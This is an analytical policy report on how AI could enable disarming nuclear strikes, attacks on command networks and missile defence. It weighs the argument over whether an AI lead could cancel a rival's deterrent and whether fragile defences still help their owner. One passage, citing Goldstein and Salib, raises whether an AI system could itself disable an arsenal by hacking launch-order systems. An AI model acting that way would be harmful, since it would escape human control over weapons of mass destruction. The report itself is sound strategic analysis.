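# AI-enabled countermeasures to nuclear weapons and the strategic effect of a fragile system

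## What nuclear countermeasures are and what AI adds to them

A nuclear countermeasure is any way to stop a rival's nuclear weapons from reaching their targets. A state can find and destroy the weapons before launch, disable the networks that carry warnings and launch orders, or intercept the missiles in flight. The United States and the Soviet Union worked on all three during the Cold War, but for most of that period neither could expect to attack the other without suffering devastating retaliation. Artificial intelligence may change this, because much of the work is picking faint signals out of large amounts of data, and much of the rest is designing and building costly machines in large numbers.

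The technical literature also uses the word "countermeasure" in nearly the opposite sense, for the decoys, jammers and similar devices that help a warhead get past a missile defence. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study of whether the United States could stop North Korean missiles, uses it this way. So does *Missile Defense System*, by the Pentagon's weapons-testing office (DOT&E), which credits the main American interceptor system with a capability against a few missiles "employing simple countermeasures". *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) warns that Russia and China have effective countermeasures within easy reach, meaning ways of getting around Golden Dome, the missile shield that the United States is planning. This report calls such devices penetration aids, and uses "nuclear countermeasure" only for something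 a state uses against a rival's nuclear weapons.

### Second-strike capability and the forces that provide it

Nuclear deterrence works when a state considering an attack expects that its victim could still inflict unacceptable damage in return. Strategists call the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack a second-strike capability. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, called it the cornerstone of deterrence in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. The size of an arsenal matters less than how much of it would survive an attack and could still receive orders. A single armed submarine that nobody can find gives its owner a stronger second strike than a thousand warheads at one airfield.

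*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that nine states owned 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. Most belonged to the United States and Russia. About 4,012 were on missiles or at bomber bases, ready for use. China had about 620 warheads, nearly all stored away from their launchers.

Nuclear weapons sit on four main kinds of launcher, which survive attack in different ways. Missiles in silos have known positions and depend on armour. An attacker needs almost a direct hit to destroy a silo, as Pimpale (2026) notes in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. Silo missiles also react fastest and have the communications that are hardest to disrupt. Mobile launchers are large trucks that carry missiles. They are easy to destroy once found, so they depend on moving and hiding. Submarines are the hardest to find because seawater is almost opaque to radar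 and other electromagnetic signals. But most states keep only a fraction of them at sea in peacetime, as Pimpale notes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* Bombers are easy targets on the ground, but their crews can take off at short notice, and a commander can recall a bomber, unlike a missile.

If a state keeps several of these forces, an attacker must solve several different problems within the same few minutes. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026) argues that if the United States gave up its silos, a rival could destroy its bombers at their bases and its submarines in port with relatively few weapons. The silos force the attacker to commit a very large part of its own arsenal to the missile fields alone. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), the American combination arose because each military service wanted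 part of the arsenal early in the Cold War, and the Pentagon only later argued that the strengths of the different forces complement one another. The resulting force has 400 missiles in 450 silos, 14 submarines and two types of bomber. Britain relies on submarines alone, while Russia and China carry missiles on trucks, which American voters would probably not accept on their highways.

A state can also protect its silo-based missiles by adopting a policy of launch on warning, which means firing them when satellites and radars report an incoming attack, before any warhead has landed. A missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and crews must use part of that time to detect the launch, judge whether it is real and report it upwards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) estimates that a US president would then have "at most twelve minutes" to decide. The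 Carnegie Endowment (2019) warned that, with so little time, the president might fail to respond to a real attack or might order a nuclear response to a false alarm. Kristensen and Korda estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads are on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. China is developing an early-warning system to go with its new silo fields.

### Three families of nuclear countermeasure

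A disarming strike would destroy enough of a rival's nuclear weapons before launch to leave it unable to retaliate effectively. The attacker would have to find each mobile launcher and submarine, track it, pass its position to a weapon and hit it before it moved. AI would take over combining sensor data and recognizing targets. At sea, it could combine data from sonar, magnetic detectors that pick up steel hulls, and satellite radar that may show a submarine's faint wake on the surface. On land, it would sort through more satellite images than human analysts can look at. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out in the same 80,000 Hours interview that China parades its launchers through Beijing, so pictures for training an algorithm are easy to get.

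Recognition is only one step, however. Horowitz observes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that an attacker who knows where a truck is must still send that information to a weapon, which must then fly there. In the meantime, the truck can drive away. Better image analysis shortens the search but doesn't reduce the weapon's flight time.

A state could try to stop a rival from using its nuclear weapons, without destroying them, by disabling its command and warning networks. The American network has more than 150 systems, including infrared satellites that detect the heat of a launch, ground radars, command centres and the communications that link leaders to forces. An attack on the warning systems would make it harder to launch on warning, and an attack on communications could delay the order to retaliate. AI could help find software weaknesses faster and track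 command posts that move by road or air. Winter-Levy thinks such an operation might at most give the attacker time to strike submarines and launchers. Even disabling the whole network might not prevent retaliation, because some states have prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry sealed letters in which the prime minister may have instructed the commander to retaliate.

Interception is the last chance to stop a weapon, and what a defender can do depends on where the missile is in its flight. The American Physical Society divides the flight into three phases and gives their lengths for a missile from North Korea to the United States:

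- **Boost phase**, three to five minutes. The rocket engines are burning and their exhaust is bright, so the missile is easy to see. An interceptor has very little time to reach it and must start from nearby, which is why designers propose to put interceptors on drones or in orbit.
- **Midcourse phase**, about 20 to 30 minutes. The engines have stopped, and the warhead coasts through space together with debris and any penetration aids. The defender has more time here, but there is no air to slow a light decoy more than a heavy warhead, so the two can follow the same path.
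- **Terminal phase**, less than a minute. The warhead re-enters the atmosphere at an altitude of about 100 kilometres. Interceptors must stand very close to whatever they protect.

A missile defence needs sensors, interceptors and a command network that links them, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on the subject explains. AI could contribute mainly to the command network. It could predict a missile's path from the first seconds of tracking, help with discrimination (telling real warheads from decoys and debris) and assign interceptors to targets faster than a human crew. Senior American officers already expect AI to have a key role in Golden Dome's command system, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*.

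A state can combine these methods. Pimpale notes that the better its missile defence, the less thorough its first strike has to be, because interceptors can stop some of the missiles that survive. A defence that would fail against a full Russian attack might work against a ragged retaliation, the weakened and poorly coordinated response of a force that has already been struck. The American Physical Society applies a stricter standard. Since even one warhead on a city would be a catastrophe, it holds that a defence protects decisively only when it is nearly perfect. Much of the disagreement about fragile systems is over which of these standards a government would apply.

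### AI inside the weapon and AI behind it

In all the tasks above, AI runs inside the weapon system when it is used, for example in a sonar processor or a battle-management centre. AI can also be used in the weapon's research and production. An interceptor designed by AI might have no machine learning on board.

Pimpale's concern is mostly about AI used to develop and produce weapons. The satellites, interceptors and accurate missiles needed for a disarming strike are physically possible, Pimpale argues, but states have gone without them because of the cost. For example, a star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out its own orientation, can sell for more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. The difference goes largely on research and qualification testing, which cheap machine labour could take over. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) looks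 at the same prospect from the defender's side. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade, and the first of the new American missile submarines, begun in 2020, was due to be finished in 2031. If AI speeds up science appreciably, a rival could invent ways to defeat such forces faster than their owner can modify them.

In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) consider both routes. They imagine a state with tens of millions of artificial Oppenheimers working on new weapons, and they also ask whether an AI system could itself disable an arsenal, perhaps by hacking the systems that transmit launch orders. They are unsure that it could, partly because nuclear weapons are old, simple machines without network connections. Horowitz considers only algorithms that perform a specific task, so Horowitz's prediction that tracking software will disappoint is compatible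 with Pimpale's prediction that interceptors will become cheap.

This distinction matters for fragility because software inside the weapon can fail when the world no longer resembles its training data, whereas hardware that AI helped to design fails in more familiar ways that engineers have long experience of testing for. That hardware still has to be tested, however cheap it is to design. Pimpale concedes that research would eventually stop getting faster because the AI systems would have to wait for people to run experiments. Part of the star tracker's price also pays for the work of showing that it is dependable. The owner loses nothing if AI does that work equally well for less money, but if the owner simply does less of it, the device is cheaper and its reliability is less certain.

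Both kinds of AI are already entering military use. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) expects AI to be highly valuable in warhead design and to pose little risk there. He considers current language models too brittle for intelligence analysis that informs nuclear decisions. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) says the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to put AI tools into their conventional forces and nuclear command systems. Kristensen and Korda believe that the tools in nuclear command are mostly used for support work so far, such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance.

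### Reliability, fragility and the reliability gap

Engineers define reliability as the probability that an item will perform its intended function for a given time under given conditions. Adams stresses in *Reliability*, a NASA note, that a statement of reliability is incomplete if it leaves out any of these parts. A car that starts on 98 of 100 ordinary mornings is 98 per cent reliable at starting in ordinary weather, but that figure doesn't show how reliably it would start at thirty below zero. The relevant conditions for a nuclear countermeasure are a nuclear war and an opponent who is working hard to make it fail.

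A fragile system works in expected conditions but tends to fail broadly when conditions change or someone attacks it. For example, a map app may guide thousands of drivers correctly for years, then send them all to a bridge on the day it closes. Unlike occasional misses, these failures happen together, so a second attempt with the same system may fail for the same reason as the first.

In 1983, sunlight reflecting off clouds caused the Soviet early-warning satellites to report an American missile, as the Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* recounts. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the alarm was false and reported a malfunction. The system contained no machine learning. A modern algorithm for the same job would have a further weakness because, as Horowitz points out, its makers would have to train it on simulated nuclear attacks, as there is no large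 collection of real ones.

The reliability gap is the difference in reliability between two states' nuclear countermeasures. Ordinary conditions can hide such a gap. Two cars might both start every morning in summer, but in a hard frost one starts nine times in ten and the other five times in ten, a gap of 40 percentage points. The owners can discover this by waiting for a frost, but states cannot wait for real use to reveal the gap between their countermeasures. Testing a cyber operation on a rival's real command network might look like the start of an attack, so the attacker must practise on a model. Winter-Levy notes that the model will only be as good as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system.

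Each government will therefore act on an estimate of the gap, and that estimate may be far off. Horowitz describes a common pattern in which people first expect too much of a new technology and later, often after accidents, trust it too little. Overconfidence in an algorithm that identifies missile launches could do far more harm than overconfidence in a calculator at a restaurant. Judging someone else's technology is even harder. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* cites the surprise over Sputnik in 1957 and over the Chinese AI company DeepSeek as signs that great powers do not see each other's progress clearly. The owner of a countermeasure has test results that its rival lacks, but only the rival knows which decoys and tricks it is keeping back for a war. If two states own such systems and one system is more fragile, which state gains, and could either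 know?

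## Whether a lead in AI could cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent

Pimpale argues in two 2026 essays that a state with a large lead in AI could build a countermeasure good enough to disarm a nuclear rival, two to five years after gaining the lead. Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that any leader would trust such a system enough to attack. The two sides agree on more of the engineering than this suggests. They differ mainly over how fast the victim could adapt and how sure of success the attacker would need to be.

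### Nuclear primacy before AI

The claim that new technology could end the nuclear stalemate is at least twenty years old. In *The End of MAD?*, Lieber and Press (2006) argued that the United States was close to "nuclear primacy", meaning that it could conceivably destroy the long-range nuclear forces of Russia and China in a first strike. (MAD is mutual assured destruction, in which each side could destroy the other even after absorbing an attack.) The paper took Russia as the hardest case. In *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, Lieber and Press (2016) recall using the same models with which Cold War analysts had shown that a disarming strike could not work. With modern accuracy and a smaller Russian arsenal, the models showed that such a strike could work.

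Better accuracy accounts for much of the increase in silos' vulnerability. The Belfer Center's 2017 brief *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* puts the chance that a warhead from an American submarine would destroy a hardened silo at about 9 per cent in 1985 and about 90 per cent by 2017. If a rival has 200 silos and each warhead hits or misses independently, two warheads per silo would leave about 166 silos standing at the 1985 figure and about two at the 2017 figure. Destroying every silo is still much harder than destroying most of them. At the 2017 figure, the chance of destroying all 200 is 13 per cent with two warheads per silo, 82 per cent with three and 98 per cent with four. The attacker would need 800 warheads for that 98 per cent chance, and would still have to destroy any missiles carried by submarines and trucks.

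In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press also thought that better sensors were making mobile weapons easier to find, and that arms control was making nuclear forces more vulnerable. Treaties that cut only nuclear weapons left fewer targets, while the conventional weapons and sensors that threatened those targets kept improving. Lieber and Press therefore advised the United States to improve its ability to attack rivals' nuclear forces and to avoid reducing its own.

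Safranchuk (2006), in *Beyond MAD*, reported that Russian commentators found the argument's logic flawed, its method questionable and its publication irresponsible. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, objected that Lieber and Press had no technically valid basis for suggesting that American missile submarines were becoming vulnerable. This is a serious gap, since the vulnerability of submarines at sea cannot be judged from the silo figures.

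Lieber and Press concede that many countries could make their forces much harder to destroy "given enough time and motivation", and China seems to have had both. In 2006 they described China's nuclear modernization as glacial, but China now has about 620 warheads and new silo fields. If the United States ever had nuclear primacy over China, it has probably been losing that primacy since then.

### Pimpale's argument from cost

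Early claims about AI and deterrence were less specific. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that the leading state would use AI to invent new weapons and gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead that its rivals could never close. It cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that the military advantage "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents" and that a lead of months might be enough. This claim is hard to assess because nobody knows what the new weapons would be.

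Pimpale's version is easier to examine because it mostly needs weapons and sensors that engineers already understand, in far larger numbers. Pimpale lists six things that an attacker would have to do at the same time:

- Prevent launch on warning, by striking too fast for the victim to react or by disrupting the warning system.
- Find every missile submarine and destroy them all within minutes.
- Find and destroy the mobile launchers.
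- Destroy all the silos.
- Intercept any missiles that survive.
- Overcome the nuclear taboo, the reluctance of leaders to use nuclear weapons at all.

The attacker's best chance would be a surprise attack in peacetime. The silos, airfields, submarine ports and garrisons for missile trucks are in known positions, so the attacker would only have to search for a handful of submarines at sea. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could reach inland targets in under ten minutes, but Pimpale estimates that leaders would need at least fifteen to assess the attack and order a reply. During a crisis, the victim would send its trucks and more of its submarines into hiding, making the attack much harder.

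AI affects the taboo against using nuclear weapons mainly by making missiles more accurate. Pimpale cites a 1986 simulation in which fallout from an attack on American missile silos killed between 2.2 and 14.9 million people. A more accurate missile can destroy a silo with a much smaller warhead, and Pimpale thinks this could reduce the death toll to tens of thousands. Whether a leader would find that number easier to accept is a political question.

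Pimpale's claim that cost, rather than physics, has held states back rests on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side spends to add a weapon with what the other must spend to neutralize it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, missile defence is a losing strategy because the defender spends ten dollars for every dollar its rival spends. If AI let the leading state build the interceptor for $100,000 while the rival, without such AI, still paid $1 million per missile, the leading state would spend ten cents for every dollar its rival spent and could outbuild it indefinitely.

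These prices are illustrative, and the conclusion depends heavily on how far the interceptor's price falls. The drop from $10 million to $100,000 is a hundredfold cut, but Pimpale forecasts in the same essay that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper. A tenfold cut would bring the interceptor to $1 million, and the two sides would then break even only if one interceptor were enough for each missile. A missile with several warheads or good penetration aids would require more.

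A first strike also changes the cost ratio. If the strike destroys nine missiles in ten, the victim has to buy ten missiles, for $10 million, to have one left to fire. Even the $10 million interceptor then breaks even, although its owner must also pay for the weapons that destroyed the other nine. This is why Pimpale worries about missile defence while admitting that defence against an intact arsenal will probably remain implausible.

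Pimpale uses the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to estimate how much AI could save. Research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and sales and administration take another 21 or 22 per cent. Most of this pays for thinking, which AI might do for very little. The other 31 to 51 per cent goes on building and launching rockets. If research and administration became free and production costs stayed the same, total costs would fall by roughly half to two thirds. To cut total costs to a tenth, production costs would also have to fall by 68 to 80 per cent. That is possible, because production includes the work of quality and test engineers, and the price of each component covers its maker's own research. But the savings would have to spread through the whole supply chain.

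### How far AI has come and what remains physical

AI has advanced faster than Pimpale assumed. In the longer essay, Pimpale assumes that the models of 2026 succeed at 80 per cent of software tasks that take a person an hour, and expects models to manage tasks of several days in the early 2030s, with large-scale automation of software and design following in the mid-2030s. As of December 2026, the strongest public models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

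AI's skill at writing software doesn't show that it can design an interceptor, and Pimpale notes that models have been weaker at physical reasoning than at code and mathematics. Still, a government that doesn't expect cheap engineering until the mid-2030s is probably overestimating how much time it has.

As design gets faster, the other steps take up a larger share of the schedule. Pimpale cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one part of a job can't save more time than that part originally took. If a project takes two years to design and four to build, construction would still take four years even with perfect AI designers.

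Much of the work on nuclear countermeasures is of this slower kind. Engineers have to run experiments and wait for the results. Factories have to make huge numbers of interceptors to a consistent standard, which depends partly on skills that workers learn on the job and rarely write down. Rockets have to carry the satellites into orbit, and the number of launches each year is limited. A silo for one American interceptor costs about $21 million, mostly for manual labour and materials, and Pimpale doesn't expect AI to speed up its construction much. Pimpale allows three to five years to build an effective defence against a weakened retaliation. Better robots might shorten this, but the forecast doesn't depend on them.

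The attacker also has to stay ahead for all of those years. Pimpale puts the American lead over China at about seven months. If the lead stayed that short, China would have equally good AI long before the United States finished building, and could use it to protect its own forces. The argument therefore depends on the lead growing. Pimpale expects it to grow, partly because better AI helps to develop still better AI, and partly because governments may stop companies' secrets from leaking. But Pimpale is unsure which country would pull ahead, and thinks slower progress would favour China, whose greater industrial capacity would help it build chips and power data centres.

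### Why Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect deterrence to hold

Winter-Levy and Lalwani put more weight on the leader who would have to order the strike. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani imagines telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to believe that the system had correctly identified every decoy, and then launch hundreds or perhaps thousands of nuclear weapons.

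An attacker could not test the whole operation before the war. It could practise parts of it, sometimes realistically. According to the Belfer Center brief, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea during periods of the Cold War. But trailing submarines is different from destroying all of them within the same few minutes as every silo and truck, while the victim does everything it can to interfere.

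Armed forces also take time to absorb new technology. Winter-Levy expects testing, developing new doctrine and rehearsing thousands of steps to take much longer than the technical breakthrough, especially since a visible mistake could provoke the rival into striking first. Pimpale doesn't really dispute this, and concedes that a disarming strike would need extraordinary coordination among many people with no leaks.

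Meanwhile the victim would respond, and many of its options are cheap. It could build decoys, hang netting over roads or drive its launchers faster. Pimpale estimates that a state could cover remote roads with tunnels of metal mesh and fabric in weeks to months, which would defeat most imaging satellites. Pimpale argues that the attacker, with better AI, would still find a way around each fix faster than the victim could invent the next. That may be true of designing the countermeasures, but the attacker might have to build and launch a new kind of satellite to see through a fabric tunnel, which would take much longer than building the tunnel.

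AI could also help the side that is hiding its forces. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, RAND researcher Edward Geist thinks AI may improve military deception more than it improves surveillance, and so act as a "fog of war machine". *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, however, finds no clear evidence that any credible change to existing forces would protect them against the weaknesses AI might find.

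The answer depends largely on who the rival is. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, takes a position between the two camps, arguing that a nuclear deterrent gives its owner time and that its long-run value depends on what the owner can do with that time. China has its own AI industry and could keep improving its forces, so the United States could probably not disarm it. Russia has far more warheads than China but almost no AI industry, and the smaller nuclear states have neither advantage.

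Pimpale expects Russia to rely on open models several years behind the best. A gap that long could last through an entire two-to-five-year building programme, but a gap of seven months would be too short. Russia would still have its cheap options, but no AI of its own to look for better ones.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy accepts that a window of vulnerability could open if a state turned progress in AI into military advantage faster than its rivals could adjust. Such a window may have opened between the 1960s and the 1980s, when the Soviet Union was slow to make its submarines quieter, although the American advantage was never enough for a disarming strike.

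Secrecy could widen such a window. A rival can see satellites and interceptors being launched and prepare for them, but it may never learn that the United States has better software for analysing images it already collects. However, the attacker Pimpale describes also needs missile defence to stop the weapons that the search misses. A large constellation of interceptors can't be hidden, so an attacker that relied on surprise would have to do without much of that defence.

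### How sure an attacker would have to be

Simple arithmetic shows why an attacker would want to be nearly certain. Let *p* be the probability that a disarming strike succeeds, *V* the value of success to the attacker and *D* the cost of failure, with both measured against leaving things as they are. The strike has a positive expected value when

*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* > 0, or *p* > *D* / (*V* + *D*).

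Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, applies the same condition to a state deciding whether to deploy a dangerous AI system, and adds a term for the cost of the investment. That term drops out here if the attacker has already paid for its weapons.

A leader who thinks that a failed attack would be as bad as a successful one would be good needs a better than even chance of success to justify attacking. If failure would be 19 times as bad, the chance must be better than 95 per cent, and if it would be 100 times as bad, just over 99 per cent. Nobody can measure this ratio, but it is probably high for a state at peace, which has a great deal to lose and may have little to gain.

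Such success rates are hard to reach in a complicated operation. If an attacker must complete five independent tasks and has a 99 per cent chance of succeeding at each, the chance that all five succeed is 95.1 per cent, slightly below what the attacker needs when *D* is 20 times *V*. When *D* is 100 times *V*, it needs about 99.8 per cent on every task. Missile defence lowers this requirement because it can make up for some failures in the other tasks, which is why Pimpale's plan depends on it so much. But the defence itself has to work, and Winter-Levy points out that a single missed submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads.

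The attacker's estimate of *p* may also be wrong. Suppose that its tests indicate a 99 per cent chance of success, but there is a 4 per cent chance that the system has a hidden flaw that would make it fail completely in a war. The true chance of success is then 0.96 × 0.99, or 95.0 per cent, and the strike is no longer worthwhile when *D* is 20 times *V*. To justify the strike, the attacker must be more than 96 per cent sure that no such flaw exists. Separate tests of the parts seem unlikely to justify that much confidence in an operation that nobody has carried out.

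When Winter-Levy discusses a strike that destroys 90 per cent of Russian or Chinese weapons, the figure is the share of the arsenal destroyed, not the probability of success. Such a strike would leave China with about 62 of its 620 or so warheads. An attacker could be certain of destroying 90 per cent of the arsenal and still have almost no chance of disarming its rival.

### What the calculation leaves out

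The calculation allows only two outcomes, but a real strike could have many. Winter-Levy describes a long dispute over how much this matters. The dominant academic view is that unless a state can be very confident of destroying all of a rival's weapons, the number that survive hardly matters, because even a few would be devastating. The other view, known as damage limitation, has long been American policy. Its supporters see a great difference between losing two cities and losing 20, and think it is worth holding a rival's weapons at risk even without hope of destroying them all.

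On the second view, an imperfect defence can lower the chance of success an attacker needs, because it reduces the harm the attacker suffers if the attack fails. If interceptors cut *D* from 100 times *V* to 20 times *V*, the attacker needs a 95 per cent chance of success instead of 99. On the first view, interceptors change little. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes optimists who go further and hold that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly, because a small chance of retaliation is enough.

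Even a very good chance of success may not persuade a leader to attack. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during the several years when it had nuclear weapons and the Soviets had none to retaliate with. Winter-Levy argues that American leaders didn't want another war or the role of aggressor, and doubted that the public would tolerate a nuclear attack. One could include these considerations in the formula by making *V* smaller or even negative, but then the decision would depend mostly on the choice of *V*, which the formula doesn't help with. That choice would also vary between governments. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that an authoritarian state might accept losses that a democracy would not.

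A state might also benefit from a countermeasure without using it. Pimpale thinks that a state with nuclear primacy could credibly threaten to win almost any war, and that this leverage could reshape the balance of power even if the state never fired a weapon. Its rival would only have to fear that the strike might work, so the state would not need to be 95 per cent sure of success. It could start with small demands, none of which seemed worth a nuclear war, although nobody can reliably predict which demand would lead to one.

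Winter-Levy is sceptical of this kind of leverage. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times the economic strength of North Korea, yet they can rarely make it do anything it strongly opposes. The example shows that wealth gives little leverage over a state with a working deterrent. It is weaker evidence about a state that has begun to doubt its deterrent, the case that interests Pimpale.

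The formula also assumes that waiting is safe, but a leader may expect an attack. Suppose that the rival will strike first with probability *q* if the leader waits, causing a loss of *L*, and that a successful strike by the leader would remove this danger. The leader then does better by striking whenever *p* is greater than (*D* − *qL*) / (*V* + *D*). If *D* and *L* are both 20 times *V*, the threshold is 95 per cent with no fear of attack, 86 per cent if the leader sees a 10 per cent chance of being struck, and 48 per cent at even odds. Tan finds a more extreme version of this effect in the race to build advanced AI. When a catastrophe would hurt both sides equally whoever caused it, its size does not affect the choice between going first and going second, so it no longer discourages either side from going first.

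Fear would also affect the weaker state, probably long before the stronger one had finished building its countermeasure. Goldstein and Salib, in a commentary published by LawAI, expect states to adopt high-risk strategies to preserve their ability to retaliate if advanced AI threatens it. Pimpale expects larger arsenals, shorter decision times, more reliance on launch on warning, and attacks on the rival's satellites and AI industry. Winter-Levy adds that a government worried about its communications might let lower-ranking officers launch weapons, which would make the deterrent harder to disable but an accident more likely. A rival that didn't know the countermeasure would fail in a war would still have reason to do all this.

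## The case that an imperfect defence still helps its owner

Most policy papers in favour of American missile defence argue that a system which stops only some warheads can still prevent a war or make one less destructive. They are mainly about ordinary missile defence, and seldom discuss a system that works in tests and then fails all at once. Some of their arguments hold up much better than others if a defence might fail this way.

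Payne (2025), in *Why Does America Need Golden Dome?*, notes that no administration since 1976 has deployed defences to make the United States less vulnerable to Russian or Chinese long-range missiles. The 44 interceptors in Alaska and California are meant to stop North Korean missiles. President Trump's order of January 2025 changed the goal to a shield against all opponents, which he said would be "very close to 100 percent" effective (Harrison, 2025, *Golden Dome is a Trillion Dollar Gambit*).

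The think-tank papers call for much less. Soofer's Atlantic Council report, *'First, we will defend the homeland'* (2025), proposes a defence that could handle about 100 Russian or Chinese warheads. Costlow's *Vulnerability Is No Virtue and Defense Is No Vice* (2022) calls for one that could eventually defeat hundreds. Costlow works at the National Institute for Public Policy, which also published Ellis's *Re-examining National Missile Defense Strategy* (2025). Ellis thinks complete coverage of the country is about as unrealistic as complete protection against contagious viruses, but that a partial defence could still make rivals doubt their threats.

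### Doubt in the attacker's mind

Advocates of imperfect defences worry most about a small attack. In a war over Taiwan, for example, China might strike a few American ports to stop troops from sailing. It would want to do enough damage to make the United States give up, but too little to provoke a massive reply. China would have to predict the damage to plan such an attack, and Soofer argues that a defence makes the damage unpredictable. The attack might achieve nothing and still bring retaliation.

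Costlow describes three ways the attacker could respond, each with a drawback. It could fire more missiles, but the United States might interpret a large salvo as the start of a disarming strike. It could add penetration aids, which cost money, add weight and shorten the missile's range. It could also move its submarines closer to the American coast to leave less time for interception, though the US Navy might detect them. In *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World*, a Heritage Foundation paper, Peters (2026) thinks that hitting even a handful of targets would take dozens to hundreds of missiles, and that the attacker might then prefer not to attack.

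Suppose, for example, an attacker wants to hit five ports, and each warhead has an even chance of getting through, independently of the others. With one warhead per port, the chance of hitting all five is 3 per cent. To raise it above 95 per cent, the attacker needs seven warheads per port, or 35 in all. About half would land, hitting each port three or four times on average, and nobody would mistake an attack of that size for a limited warning.

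Doubt about the defence might also discourage a disarming strike. Soofer quotes Norman Augustine, a former US Army official, who wrote in the 1980s that Soviet planners could calculate almost exactly how many missiles they needed to destroy America's bomber bases, silos and submarines in port. They could not do so if the defender could choose at the last minute which of those targets to concentrate its interceptors on.

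All this assumes that the attacker doesn't know how to make the defence fail. An attacker that has found a reliable way to cause a shared failure, in which one fault defeats many intercept attempts at once, can go back to its original plan of five warheads for five ports. It would then be able to predict the result of the attack better than the defence's owner could.

An attacker that only suspects a flaw is in a harder position. Suppose that the defence stops all 35 warheads when it works and none when it fails, and that the attacker thinks its trick has a 70 per cent chance of working. It would then expect a 70 per cent chance of hitting all five ports, whether it fired five warheads or 35. A cautious government might well hold back at those odds, so even a fragile defence can deter a rival that doesn't fully trust its trick. But the deterrent effect then depends on the rival's doubt, which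 it can reduce by spying or by practising against its own defences.

Soofer goes further and claims that missile defences would make a disarming strike too risky "regardless of presumed effectiveness". This seems too strong, since a defence adds no risk if the attacker is sure it can switch it off. Costlow rejects bluffing with a weak system because an open society could not hide the weakness for long. But Costlow means a weakness the owner knows about. If only the rival has found the fault, the owner cannot leak it and has no reason to fix it.

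Costlow's evidence on whether American missile defence worries Russia is mixed. One paper cites a review of Russian military writing which found that the defence is a "fixation" for Russian strategists, and infers that a larger system could deter strongly. The other, Costlow (2022), *A Curious Criterion*, cites senior Russians who say that their missiles can already defeat American defences. The two may be compatible, since officials may boast in public about things that worry their planners. But if the officials believe what they say, the existing defence creates little doubt about whether Russian missiles would get through.

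Layering is the closest thing to a reply on fragility. Soofer wants different kinds of interceptor to engage a warhead in different phases of its flight, so that a decoy that fools one layer may not fool the next. If three layers each stop half of the warheads that reach them, one warhead in eight gets through. That calculation assumes that the layers fail for different reasons. If all three rely on the same satellites or the same AI tracking software to locate warheads, one error could defeat them together. When Soofer wrote, the United States had only one layer protecting its homeland and had not yet integrated the shorter-range interceptors that could add others.

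Costlow uses the risk of catastrophic failure to reassure critics who fear that a country with a good defence would be tempted to strike first. Costlow cites a list of operational risks from the strategist Colin Gray, which begins with the possibility that the defence would fail catastrophically under real conditions. This is a good reason for the owner not to attack. But it also weakens Costlow's claim that a better-defended United States could take more risks for its friends, for example in arming Ukraine, because a president who fears that the defence might collapse has little reason to feel freer to take those risks.

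### Small attacks and accidents

Costlow argues that critics judge missile defences by jobs they were never meant to do. A system built to stop 50 warheads is not a failure just because 500 would overwhelm it. Some possible launches are very small, and some are accidental. In March 2022 a malfunction during maintenance sent an Indian missile more than 75 miles into Pakistan. Even *Missile Defense Reimagined*, which warns against undermining mutual vulnerability with Russia and China, accepts that Golden Dome may offer limited protection against smaller states.

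A defence against a smaller attack needs fewer interceptors and can tolerate a higher miss rate. A defence that stops each warhead with 90 per cent probability has that same chance of stopping a single stray missile, but only a 35 per cent chance of stopping all of ten warheads. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping all ten, it would have to stop each one with about 99 per cent probability.

This advantage disappears if the warheads get through for the same reason. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a shared failure will disable the whole defence, the owner faces at least that much risk of a warhead getting through, whether one is coming or a hundred. Giving the system a limited role therefore doesn't make it less fragile.

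The size of an attack matters less than whether the attacker is trying to make the defence fail. In an accidental launch, nobody would have jammed radars, attacked software or chosen the best moment. The missile might carry its usual penetration aids, but otherwise the conditions would be fairly close to those of a test. A coercive strike by Russia or China might involve few warheads, but the attacker could have spent years studying the defence. Soofer's figure of 100 warheads describes how large an attack the system could handle, not how well it would perform against an opponent that had prepared for it.

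Fragility matters least when a launch is accidental, but accidents are not the main reason advocates want a defence. Costlow considers a system built only for accidental and unauthorized launches too narrow and too expensive for such an unlikely event. Coercive strikes would justify the cost, but they are also the attacks most likely to exploit a flaw.

### Saving some cities

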